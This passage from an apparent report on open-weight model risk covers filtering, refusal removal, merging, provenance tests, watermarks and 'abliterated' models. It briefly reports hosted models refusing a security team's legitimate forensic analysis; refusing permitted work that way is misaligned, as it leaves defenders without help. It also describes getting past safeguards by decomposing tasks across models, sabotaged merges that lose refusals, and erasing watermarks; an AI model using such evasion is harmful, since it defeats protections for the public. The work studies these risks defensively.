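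Testing a wider range of attacks makes such mistakes less likely. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many attacks in one set of tests, including fine-tuning with harmless data and attacks in several languages, so that researchers can compare defences under the same conditions. It also measures how useful the model remains after an attack, because an attacker gains nothing from a model that agrees to every request but writes nonsense. A tester who counted only refusals would report a broken safeguard, even though the attack had also destroyed the model's capability.

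**Filtering the training data** means removing texts on dangerous subjects before training, so that the model never learns their content. Removing a model's refusals only exposes knowledge that is already in the weights. If the knowledge is missing, an attacker has to find suitable texts and pay for enough training to teach it to the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that this makes filtering a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models.

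Thinking Machines Lab considers the early evidence for filtering training data promising but the question still open. A capable model might work out the missing facts from its general knowledge, and dangerous biology is hard to separate from ordinary biology. The second problem is worse in some fields than in others. A developer can leave out papers on a few pathogens with little effect on most users, but a model trained on nothing about software flaws would be bad at programming.

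OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss gives limited support for partial filtering. OpenAI removed some hazardous texts and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After both models were trained to comply, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest, so halving the data had made no clear difference. The remaining data may still have been enough for the model to learn the subject, so the result doesn't show that thorough filtering would fail.

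Filtering also offers no protection when a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt, because the model can still read and apply a text it is given. A model with a web browser can find the text itself. In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from the browser and the removal of refusals. Assessors should therefore test a filtered model with relevant documents in the prompt and with access to a search engine, since an attacker will have both.

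Developers can apply refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistant training to a finished model, but a thorough filter has to be in place before training starts. A developer who later decides the filter was too weak has to train a new model. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end chips.

### What a worst-case test can support

OpenAI's study supports roughly the conclusion that, in the summer of 2025, skilled testers with millions of dollars' worth of computing, the data they had collected and simple tools did not raise gpt-oss-120b to High, and that other open-weight models were then about as capable in biology. Later developments can't make this conclusion false, because it is limited to those conditions. The study did not test the broader claim that nobody can make gpt-oss-120b dangerous.

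The hospital group could have made a smaller statement of the same kind in year 0. It can't spend millions on an attack, but the main question is easier because its model is derived from a public one. Anyone who wants help with poisons can already use the public base model, so the group needs to find out what its own training on discharge letters adds.

Its testers could have removed the refusals from copies of both models and asked each the same questions about poisons and prescription drugs, once without tools and once with a pharmacology textbook in the prompt. Pharmacists who didn't know which model wrote each answer could then have graded them. If the grades had been about equal, the group could have reported that its letters added no measurable danger for an attacker with that textbook and, say, €5,000 for computing.

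In year 2, that report would still have helped the group assess the chat merge. The merged model refuses very little, but the testers would already have seen how useful the hospital model's answers were without refusals. The merged model could still be more capable than either of the models it was made from, so the group would have to ask it the same questions. The report would be less useful for assessing what users could do by connecting the model to software that searches the web and sends messages, because the testers had given it a textbook but no way to act on what it read.

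## How can weights become more dangerous after release?

The methods, data and tools that OpenAI's testers used on gpt-oss-120b keep improving, and people can apply the improvements to weights they downloaded years earlier. Old methods still work as new ones appear, so C(max), the best score an attacker could get, tends to rise. Whether the model also does more harm depends on how defences and rival models change.

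### What better methods add to a finished model

An early attempt to measure such gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed methods that improve a model after its main training, from better prompts to software that lets it use tools. Different studies had measured these methods on different tests, so the researchers converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

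gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the computing power needed to reach the improved score through more training alone. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly, and 75% with a search engine. If training a model to reach 75% without the search engine would take five times as much computing power, the gain is 5.

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training:

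| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as high |
| Agent software that divides up a task and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times as high |
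| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |
| Fine-tuning on explanations written by a larger model | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

The last method matters most for old weights, because the teacher model can be newer than the student. Someone who downloaded a model in 2025 can train it in 2027 on explanations from a model that did not exist when the downloaded model was tested.

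The figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and ran no experiments. Each gain applies to certain tasks, so we can't simply multiply a gain of 20 from tools by one of 9 from step-by-step reasoning to get a gain of 180. Many current models already reason step by step and use tools when their developers publish them, so a careful tester captures those gains before release. But the test misses gains from methods developed later. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which developers take protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the one considered dangerous.

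More recent results come from cybersecurity, where a program can often check automatically whether an attempt has worked. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, to improve a hacking agent. Its score on a set of hacking exercises rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point, so an agent that had solved half the exercises would now solve more than 70%. At $4 an hour for the chip, the computing would cost $32.

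OpenAI got much less improvement from training gpt-oss on hacking challenges. The exercises and models were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that how much cheap methods improve one model is a poor predictor of how much they will improve another.

Better software around a model can also raise its score. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared open-weight models with Opus, a closed model from Anthropic, at finding flaws in software. The open models did worse on the harder targets, but good agent software closed most of the gap. Further training helped too. Z.AI's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 share a base model, but only GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. Z.AI did that training itself, but anyone with enough skill and money can train downloaded weights further.

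### Restoring knowledge that a filter had left out

Filtering the training data should stay effective longer than other safeguards, because an attacker has to teach the model what is missing. Researchers have measured how much effort this takes for models used in biology. These models learn from the sequences of proteins or genes much as a language model learns from sentences. Developers often leave viruses out of the training data so that the models can't help anyone design a dangerous one.

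Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. For each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. One test measures how well a model's ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein agrees with laboratory results, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). As intended, filtering lowered the largest model's average score on viral proteins, by 0.124, and made almost no difference on other proteins.

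The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they performed as well as the unfiltered ones. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 and cost $47 to $79. Models of every size matched their unfiltered counterparts within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used for the original training.

Larger models cost more to restore. The second-largest, with 650 million weights, needed about $15 of computing at the same prices. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but they also looked again at the general language model in *Deep Ignorance*, which has 6.9 billion weights. Its filter is hundreds of times harder to undo than a refusal because it takes far more training, but they estimate the cost at under $100.

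An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), tested a filter that a developer had actually used. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model for genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. The researchers fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights for 28.9 hours on an H100. Its agreement with laboratory results on human viruses rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without such a filter. Fitting a simple statistical formula to the model's internal activity, without fine-tuning, gave nearly the same result, 0.159. Some of the useful knowledge had evidently come from the data that the filter let through.

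Neither study shows that these models can help anyone make a weapon. A correlation of 0.164 is weak, and Wei, Che and colleagues say the model's current abilities are limited and not easy to exploit. Maiwald and colleagues also measured skill with viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to actual danger.

The dollar figures also leave out the cost of finding suitable data. For proteins that cost is low, because most of the sequences are public. In other fields the data may be the main expense, and both studies suggest that similar data can't easily replace it. When Wei, Che and colleagues trained Evo 2 on related groups of viruses, it quickly learned to handle new species from those groups, but improved only slightly or not at all on a group outside its training data. Maiwald and colleagues therefore see some promise in controlling access to the most dangerous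 data. This works only until someone publishes the data. A detailed collection of poisoning cases released in year 1 could change what people can do with the hospital model more than any fall in chip prices.

### What the same money buys two years later

Better methods and cheaper chips both lower the cost of a given result. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

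cost after t years = cost at release ÷ g^t

Suppose testers spent $900,000 on modifying a model in year 0 and reported what they achieved. The table shows what the same result would cost later, under two assumed rates:

| Assumed fall in cost | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold each year | $900,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $33,000 |
| By a third each year | $900,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $267,000 |

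If the cost of an attack falls to a third each year, a report's findings about an attacker with $900,000 apply to one with $100,000 two years later. A small criminal group might then be able to pay for what only a company could afford at release. An attacker who still has $900,000 could do what would have cost $8.1 million at release, and the testers never tried attacks of that size.

The threefold rate is an illustrative assumption. Researchers have estimated how much computing better algorithms save in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but those estimates may not apply to fine-tuning. Much of that saving comes from better designs and data for new models, which an attacker who starts from fixed weights can't change. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of both pretraining and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may also get cheaper suddenly, when someone finds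 a method that needs a tenth of the computing or publishes the right dataset. A steady rate would then overestimate the cost in some years and underestimate it in others.

The cost of computing may not be what limits attackers. When training costs $80, a threefold fall in price makes no practical difference because almost anyone could already pay. Attackers also need data, the skill to run the training and, for biology, a laboratory, none of which becomes easier to get as fast as computing gets cheaper. But for ordinary users, the lowest of four levels of attacker in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the price falls from thousands of dollars to nothing on the day a more skilled group uploads its version.

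A test report stays useful for longer if it describes the attacker in specific terms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the attacker before they start testing, using six attributes, including money and time. A later reader can convert a figure such as "$900,000, six months, prices of 2025" at whatever rate then seems realistic, which isn't possible if the report mentions only a "sophisticated actor".

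### When people merge models

The chat merge in the hospital example combines a model that knows about drugs with a chatbot that refuses very little. It is hard to predict whether the merged model will keep one parent's refusals or the other's knowledge, and researchers have found quite different effects depending on which models they merged.

The reassuring evidence is that merging chat models with their own base models made them worse at avoiding toxic text but added no hazardous knowledge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, mixed with their base models in proportions from one tenth to nine tenths. The more of the base model a mix contained, the worse it did on a test of avoiding toxic text, until it was about as bad as the base. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, with Qwen's staying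 between 60% and 62%.

The same paper argues that such a merge creates no new risk because the base model is already public. This holds if the base is public and the merge contains nothing else. It doesn't cover a developer that publishes only the chat version, or the hospital's chat merge, which combines models with different abilities. A single model with both expert drug knowledge and fluent planning may be more useful to a poisoner than two models that each have one.

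*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare models that refuse harmful requests on their own but lose this restraint once merged. In experiments with nine language models and four merging methods, the merged models gave harmful answers in up to 85.4% of cases. Because these models were sabotaged, the figure does not measure how often ordinary merges go wrong, but the paper also cites earlier work in which merging weakened safeguards by accident. Good test results for the original models therefore do not show that the merged model is safe. Whoever merges them has to test the result again, which hobbyists rarely do.

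Merging can expose personal data as well. One might expect averaging to dilute what a model has memorised until nobody can extract it. Suppose a clinic keeps its own model private, averages it with a public chatbot and publishes only the result. For each weight:

merged = (private + chatbot) ÷ 2

private = 2 × merged − chatbot

Suppose a clinic averages the weights of its private model with those of a publicly available chatbot and publishes the merge. If a weight is 0.8 in the private model and 0.2 in the chatbot, it is 0.5 in the merge, and 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 gives 0.8. Anyone who knows which chatbot the clinic used, and in what proportion, can therefore rebuild the private model, apart from small rounding errors, and run extraction attacks on it, even if the clinic tested the merge thoroughly and found nothing. More complicated merging methods can't be reversed exactly because they discard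 some of the differences between the parents, and storing the merge at low precision also makes the reconstruction less accurate. It is still safer for the clinic's patients if the clinic assumes that publishing the merge means publishing both parents.

### When people divide a task between models

An attacker can combine the strengths of different models without merging them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. An attacker can give the difficult part to a strong model with good safeguards and the easy part to a weak model with poor safeguards. Each model can look safe when tested alone, the strong one because it refuses harmful requests and the weak one because it isn't capable enough to do the whole task.

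In one experiment, researchers tried to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 tasks. The strong model received only the harmless programming question, and the weak model then altered the strong model's answer. Another model, GPT-4, judged whether the program worked and contained the flaw.

The strong models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, of which Opus was the most capable. The table shows the share of the 300 tasks that succeeded. For a model working alone, it gives the better of two approaches, doing everything at once or in steps:

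| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Opus alone never succeeded, because it nearly always refused. Together with Llama 2 70B, it succeeded 42.7% of the time, without anyone breaking its safeguards. The models are now old, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge relying on artificial tasks and an automatic judge. But the jump from 3.3% to 42.7% is too large for a few judging errors to explain.

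The last two columns matter most for weights that are already public. Four of the five weak models had a higher success rate with Opus than with the less capable Haiku, although the weak models themselves had not changed. An old model can therefore become more useful to an attacker when another company launches a better one, even if the new model is hosted, closely monitored and never produces harmful text. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep testing combinations of models for as long as a model is in use.

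In the hospital example, someone might want to forge a discharge letter that entitles the holder to a large supply of painkillers. The hospital model writes excellent letters, and the chat merge will alter one without refusing. The testers in year 0 had tested each model separately, with questions about poisons and drug misuse, and had no reason to consider the letters dangerous.

### Why nobody can test every combination

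Testing combinations soon becomes impossible. The number of pairs among n models is n × (n − 1) ÷ 2, and the number of triples is n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) ÷ 6. The hospital model's five derivatives form 10 pairs and 10 triples, which a small team could test in a few weeks. For 100 derivatives the numbers are:

pairs = 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950

triples = 100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6 = 161,700

At one hour per test, testing every pair would take about seven months of continuous running, and testing every triple would take more than 18 years. Models can also be merged in different proportions, and trying nine mixes of each pair would require 44,550 tests. These figures cover only combinations within one family of derivatives, but an attacker can also use any model outside it. They also assume that someone knows about all 100 derivatives.

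Testing a well-chosen subset of model combinations can still catch many of the dangers. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a tester who paired each of the five weak models only with Opus would have found the highest success rate for four of them and a rate one percentage point below the highest for the fifth. Pairing each of 100 derivatives with the strongest hosted model available takes 100 tests. This would miss dangers that arise only between two particular derivatives, such as sabotaged models that become harmful when someone merges them.

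### Added risk and total risk

By year 2 a released model may be more capable in the hands of an attacker and yet make less difference to the world, because other models have caught up. Suppose experts could estimate the number of serious incidents a year with and without a certain model. The figures here are invented:

| | Year 0 | Year 2, same defences | Year 2, better defences |
|---|---|---|---|
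| Incidents if the model did not exist | 10 | 30 | 9 |
| Incidents with the model | 14 | 31 | 9.3 |
| Marginal risk | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |

If defences don't change, the marginal risk falls from 4 to 1 while the total risk more than doubles. By then, attackers have many other models to choose from, so removing this one would prevent little harm. Better defences lower both the total and the marginal risk.

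Researchers disagree about which of the two figures should be used to decide whether to release a model. According to Jones and colleagues' summary, Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model should be judged by the risk it adds to its environment. This view is attractive mainly because it ties the decision to its consequences. If a developer withholds a model that is no more useful to criminals than three others that are free to download, this prevents almost no harm, and hospitals, researchers and small companies lose the benefits. Under the same test, the releases that deserve the most scrutiny are those that go well beyond anything already available.

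The *International AI Safety Report 2026* objects that small increases in risk accumulate. If each of 24 successive releases raises the total risk by 3%, the total roughly doubles (1.03^24 ≈ 2.03). Developers can also justify their releases by pointing to one another. The second model adds little risk because the first is already out, the third adds little because of the second, and nobody decides whether the total risk is acceptable. The marginal test can't settle that question because it takes the existing level of risk as given.

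Marginal risk also depends on what counts as already available, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes how hard it is to agree on a baseline. A developer might defend an open release because a hosted model can do the same things, but the host can later tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. The open model then becomes the easiest way to get the capability, and its marginal risk rises again even though its weights haven't changed. The results on divided tasks further complicate the comparison, since two models that each add little risk when assessed separately may add a lot together.

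The marginal test is useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, provided the comparison includes combinations and doesn't rely on hosted models that may become unavailable. It also needs a limit on total risk, but no single developer can set that limit for all the others, so in practice assessments usually lack one.

How quickly the baseline moves depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones. According to the same thesis, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the lag in 2025 at six months to a year. If that still holds, defenders have up to about a year to prepare before a dangerous skill that first appears in a closed model reaches downloadable weights. But the lag varies widely around that average. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, already scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Iozzo's results also suggest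 that the lag in finding software flaws depends heavily on the software around the model, so it can shrink after release even if the weights stay the same.

Defenders also gain from capable open models, sometimes because these models refuse less. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a security team that needed to analyse an attacker's commands while investigating an attack. The team first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and the model helped it work out what had happened. This one case doesn't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Defenders have to protect every way in because an attacker needs only one, and early surveys of experts cited in the thesis suggest that attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

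In year 2, the hospital group might find that the chat merge helps a would-be poisoner no more than the newest free chatbot does. Its marginal risk would then be close to zero, and withdrawing it would protect hardly anyone. The pharmacies that tightened their checks need to know the absolute risk instead, because a forged order is equally dangerous whichever model wrote it.

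## Can fine-tuned and merged versions be tracked?

So far the hospital group has seemed to know about all five derivatives of its model. In practice, nobody has to tell a developer about new versions, so the group would have to find them itself. It could read what uploaders declare about their models, compare suspected derivatives with its own model, or look for a hidden mark it built into the weights before publishing them.

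### What uploaders declare

The search would start on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. It hosted over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). By September 2025 it had about two million models, according to *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d'IA en source ouverte*, a guide from the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

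Each model has a page with metadata, a set of short entries that software can read. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) traced models through three of these entries: the licence, the base model and the training datasets. The base-model entry gives the parent model and the kind of change made to it, such as fine-tuning, quantization, adding an adapter or merging.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected metadata on 1.86 million models and linked each parent model to its children, the models derived directly from it. They built on an earlier "atlas" by Horwitz and colleagues, which covered 1.1 million models. One of their smaller family trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had 18 children, five of them fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of these had children, but another 128 models descended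 from those two. Anyone who checked only Granite's direct children would have missed nearly nine in ten of its derivatives. In other families, some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

The trees contain only the links that uploaders record. If the clinic leaves the base-model entry blank, its version looks like an unrelated model. Even a complete entry doesn't show how much further training a model had or how much each parent contributed to a merge, and both affect how much of the original survives. The worst gap for privacy is in the training datasets, which only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026).

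Written documentation doesn't fill these gaps. About 67% of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had a model card, the developer's written description of the model, and half of those cards were about 240 words or shorter. Models with recorded relatives almost always had a card, but a child model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Someone re-assessing a tenth-generation model can't expect the cards to explain how the model changed at each generation.

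### From a leaking model to its descendants

In November 2025, the CNIL released Genmod, a tool it built to search these family trees. A user picks a model and gets its ancestors and descendants on Hugging Face. According to the CNIL's announcement *AI* (2026), the August 2026 version updates its data every week. A search through all generations takes about twenty seconds on average.

The CNIL wants to find models that may hold someone's personal data. If a model has memorised such data, models derived from it may have kept the data, and the person may have rights over those copies too. In *Open source AI project*, Berkouk and Charles (2025) call a model derived directly from such a model "likely" to contain the data, and they apply the same reasoning to models derived from that one.

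"Likely" is more accurate for some descendants than for others. The laptop version of the hospital model is the same model at lower precision, so it probably retains nearly everything the original memorized. The clinic version may have lost some of it, as a model in *Sleeping Secrets* lost random addresses during further training. The student model could only have learned what appeared in the hospital model's answers.

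Descent is therefore a reason to test a model, but it doesn't prove a leak. A leak in a descendant doesn't prove that its ancestor leaks either, because the clinic version may be reproducing a letter from the clinic's own files. The group would have to run the same extraction test on both models and check the letter against its records. Genmod sorts its results by number of downloads, so the group could start with the most downloaded versions.

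### Comparing weights

If an uploader leaves the base-model entry blank or fills it in wrongly, the weights can still reveal the parent. Training starts from random weights, so two models with separate starts should not resemble each other weight by weight, even if they learned from the same texts. But a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's weight pattern, as *ZipLLM* found for Llama 3.1 8B.

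Testers can check whether a resemblance between two models is more than chance by rearranging the units within one model's layers. Moving the units along with their connections does not change what the model does. The testers make 999 rearranged copies and measure how closely each copy, and the original, resembles the other model. If the two models are unrelated, the original has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the closest match, so that result has a p-value of 0.001.

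*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked when one of the models had been heavily fine-tuned. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its units, so the paper introduced another test that matches the activations inside the two models. This test is robust to such disguises and to changes in the model's design. It can also show which parts two models share, which helps with models assembled from pieces of others.

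A search of the whole platform needs a much stricter threshold than a single comparison. With a p-value threshold of 0.001, about 2,000 of two million unrelated models would match by chance. The search would also take a single computer almost four years at one minute per comparison, so the group would first have to rule out models of a different size or design.

A match also shows only that two models are related. The hospital model and the clinic version both go back to the same public base model, and so may thousands of models that have nothing to do with the hospitals. To recognise its own descendants, the group could subtract the public base from the clinic version. For each weight:

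clinic − base = (hospital − base) + (clinic − hospital)

If the clinic started from the hospital model, its model contains the hospital group's changes as well as its own, though heavy fine-tuning can make the group's changes hard to recognise. If it started from the public base, its model lacks those changes, and any overlap with them should come only from training on similar letters.

The general test should still work on merged models, because people normally merge models from the same family and the merged model keeps the family's common pattern. The test can't link a distilled student model to its teacher if the student started from its own random weights. It would correctly show that the two sets of weights are unrelated, but the student may still repeat what the teacher revealed.

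### Comparing answers

Some derivatives are available only as a service, so outside testers can compare their answers but can't inspect their weights. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers modified open-weight models through a web page and an API, including a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 without its safeguards.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs nothing else:

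1. The testers choose short random prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. They give each prompt to the suspected child and the suspected parent, and record only the first token of each answer.
3. They calculate the share of prompts on which the two models agree.
4. They do the same with several control models, which are similar in purpose to the suspected parent but unrelated to the child.
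5. They use a statistical test to check whether the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control model.

Suppose the clinic offers its version only as a service. On 1,000 prompts, its output matches the hospital model's 580 times and the closest control model's 430 times. Chance could explain a difference of a few percentage points but not one of 15, so the clinic's model is very probably related to the hospital's.

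Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. The test found 80% to 90% of the true parent–child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it reported were correct. The largest of these models had 4 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading open-weight models have, so the accuracy may differ for those.

The share of correct flags also depends on how many derivatives are in the pool. Suppose a test finds 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 in 100 unrelated models. If 50 of 10,000 models descend from the hospital model, the test flags about 43 of them and about 100 others, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. As with membership inference, other evidence, such as an upload date or a mention of discharge letters, can narrow the pool first.

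The researchers acknowledge that heavy fine-tuning can change a model's answers so much that the test misses the connection, and that models with similar training data can agree often without being related. They also assumed that the maker of the derivative doesn't know about the test. Someone who does could deliberately alter the answers. The choice of control models would be particularly important for the hospital group. If the controls didn't include the public base model and some of its other medical derivatives, the test might mistake a model that only shares that base for a derivative of the group's own model.

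For tracking a distilled model, comparing answers is more useful than comparing weights, but the group couldn't tell from a high rate of agreement whether the start-up had copied the weights or only the behaviour.

### Marks built in before release

A developer can prepare for the search by hiding a mark in the model. For one kind of mark, called a fingerprint, the developer trains the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If the hospital model answers "Which ward has the blue piano?" with "Ward 17", and an unknown chatbot gives the same answer, the chatbot is almost certainly related to the hospital model. The developer can easily ask the question through an API, but once the question becomes public, anyone can train the model to stop giving that answer.

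A watermark marks everything a model writes. In the best-known method, a secret key selects a quarter of all tokens as "green" at each step, depending on the previous token, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the result is:

z = (g − 0.25 × T) ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75 × T)

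An unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green ones. A text with 80 has a z of 4.9, which an unmarked text would reach about once in two million cases.

Companies that host their models add the watermark with separate software that runs as the model picks each token. Anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave that software out, so the developer of an open-weight model has to train the preference for green tokens into the weights. Later changes to the weights can weaken that preference.

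Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, measured how well watermarks survive changes to a model. They put several watermarks into Llama 2 7B, changed the model in ways users commonly do, and had each version write 100 texts. The table shows the share of texts in which they still detected the watermark, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The GaussMark method adds small random numbers to some of the weights.

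| Change to the marked model | Green-token watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Merge with the unmarked original, ratio 0.3 | 82% | 82% |
| Merge with the unmarked original, ratio 0.5 | 50% | 68% |
| Merge with the unmarked original, ratio 0.7 | 17% | 33% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths problems, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

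Quantization hardly affects the marks, but merging and fine-tuning can nearly erase them, even unintentionally. A low detection rate per text matters less when there are many texts to check. Someone who can generate 100 letters with a suspect model only needs to find clearly more marked letters than chance would produce, while someone with a single forged letter has to rely on the detection rate in the table.

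When Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small model on about 9 billion tokens of marked text instead of 40 million, more of the mark survived fine-tuning. They warn that this much training would be expensive for large models and that the mark still faded during long fine-tuning on general text.

Hugging Face hosts over 40,000 merged models, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). Their training method makes a model's watermark more likely to survive merging. At each training step, they blend the model with its unwatermarked original in a random proportion, check how well the blend produces the watermark, and adjust the model accordingly. For one common merging method, this raised the watermark's detection rate by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51.

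Fine-tuning remains the bigger problem. In the same study, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject a model was fine-tuned for, and to 28–40% on other subjects. The clinic version's mark would therefore be weakest in medical letters, the texts the group would most want to trace. *OpenStamp* (2026) presents a watermark that lasted longer than three others when researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, but all four weakened.

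Distillation may pass a watermark on. Developers can watermark a model by training it on text from a watermarked one, and the start-up did much the same when it trained its student on the hospital model's answers. If the hospital model had been watermarked, the student might have picked up the watermark without the start-up noticing.

But the hospital group published its weights in year 0 without a mark. If it adds one to a new version in year 2, the copies already downloaded and everything made from them will remain unmarked.

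### How licence terms get lost

Developers often attach conditions to their weights, some of which are supposed to apply to every later version. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) distinguishes several families of licence. Copyleft licences require derivatives to carry the same terms. Responsible AI licences (RAIL) forbid certain harmful uses and generally extend these restrictions to derivatives. Llama and Gemma models come with their developers' own terms. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost anything.

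In practice, many licence restrictions are missing from derived models. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 recorded pairs of parent and child models and found that the child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of pairs, or about 48,000. Most of the changes were away from commercial or restrictive terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids several uses, including producing pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When the licence of a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither the use restrictions nor the requirement to pass on the Gemma agreement.

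Changing a model's licence does not always break the original terms, because some licences allow it. The original conditions may still bind users when the label is wrong. But someone who downloads a third-generation model marked "MIT" has no reason to look for a ban in the original model's licence.

Licence terms also get lost between datasets, models and the applications built on them. *Don't Trust the Label* examined 87,639 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, all with every licence known, and found that 37.5% lost at least one category of licence terms. The rate could be higher or lower in chains with undocumented licences.

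Even if the hospital group had published its model under a licence that forbade attempts to identify patients, the hobbyist could still have labelled the chat merge "MIT" when uploading it. The group could have objected once it found the merge, but the licence would not have helped the group find it.

### Counting models without safeguards

Some derivatives are easy to find because their makers advertise them. "Abliterated" is a common label for models whose weights have been altered to stop them refusing requests. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026), an NPR report. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, including models tagged "uncensored" and "heretic", the name of a program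 that automates the change.

The change now takes as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it used to take a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that anyone with a laptop for about $400 can now do it. The evidence on consequences is still anecdotal. One person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and several X users said they had produced pornography. Security researchers and police also have legitimate uses for such models.

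The counts depend on labels that uploaders choose, and nobody has tested all the labelled models. One uploader states that a model labelled "abliterated" still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Other models have lost their safeguards but carry no such label. Some lost them by accident, so even their makers may not know. The hobbyist who merged the hospital model with a permissive chatbot, for example, might have labelled the result "medical assistant".

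The tenfold increase since 2024 is still too large to be just a trend in labeling, especially as making such models has become much easier. But 6,500 models are only about 0.3% of everything on the platform. The counts are a better measure of how many people advertise such models than of how many exist or how often people use them.

### How Hugging Face applies its rules

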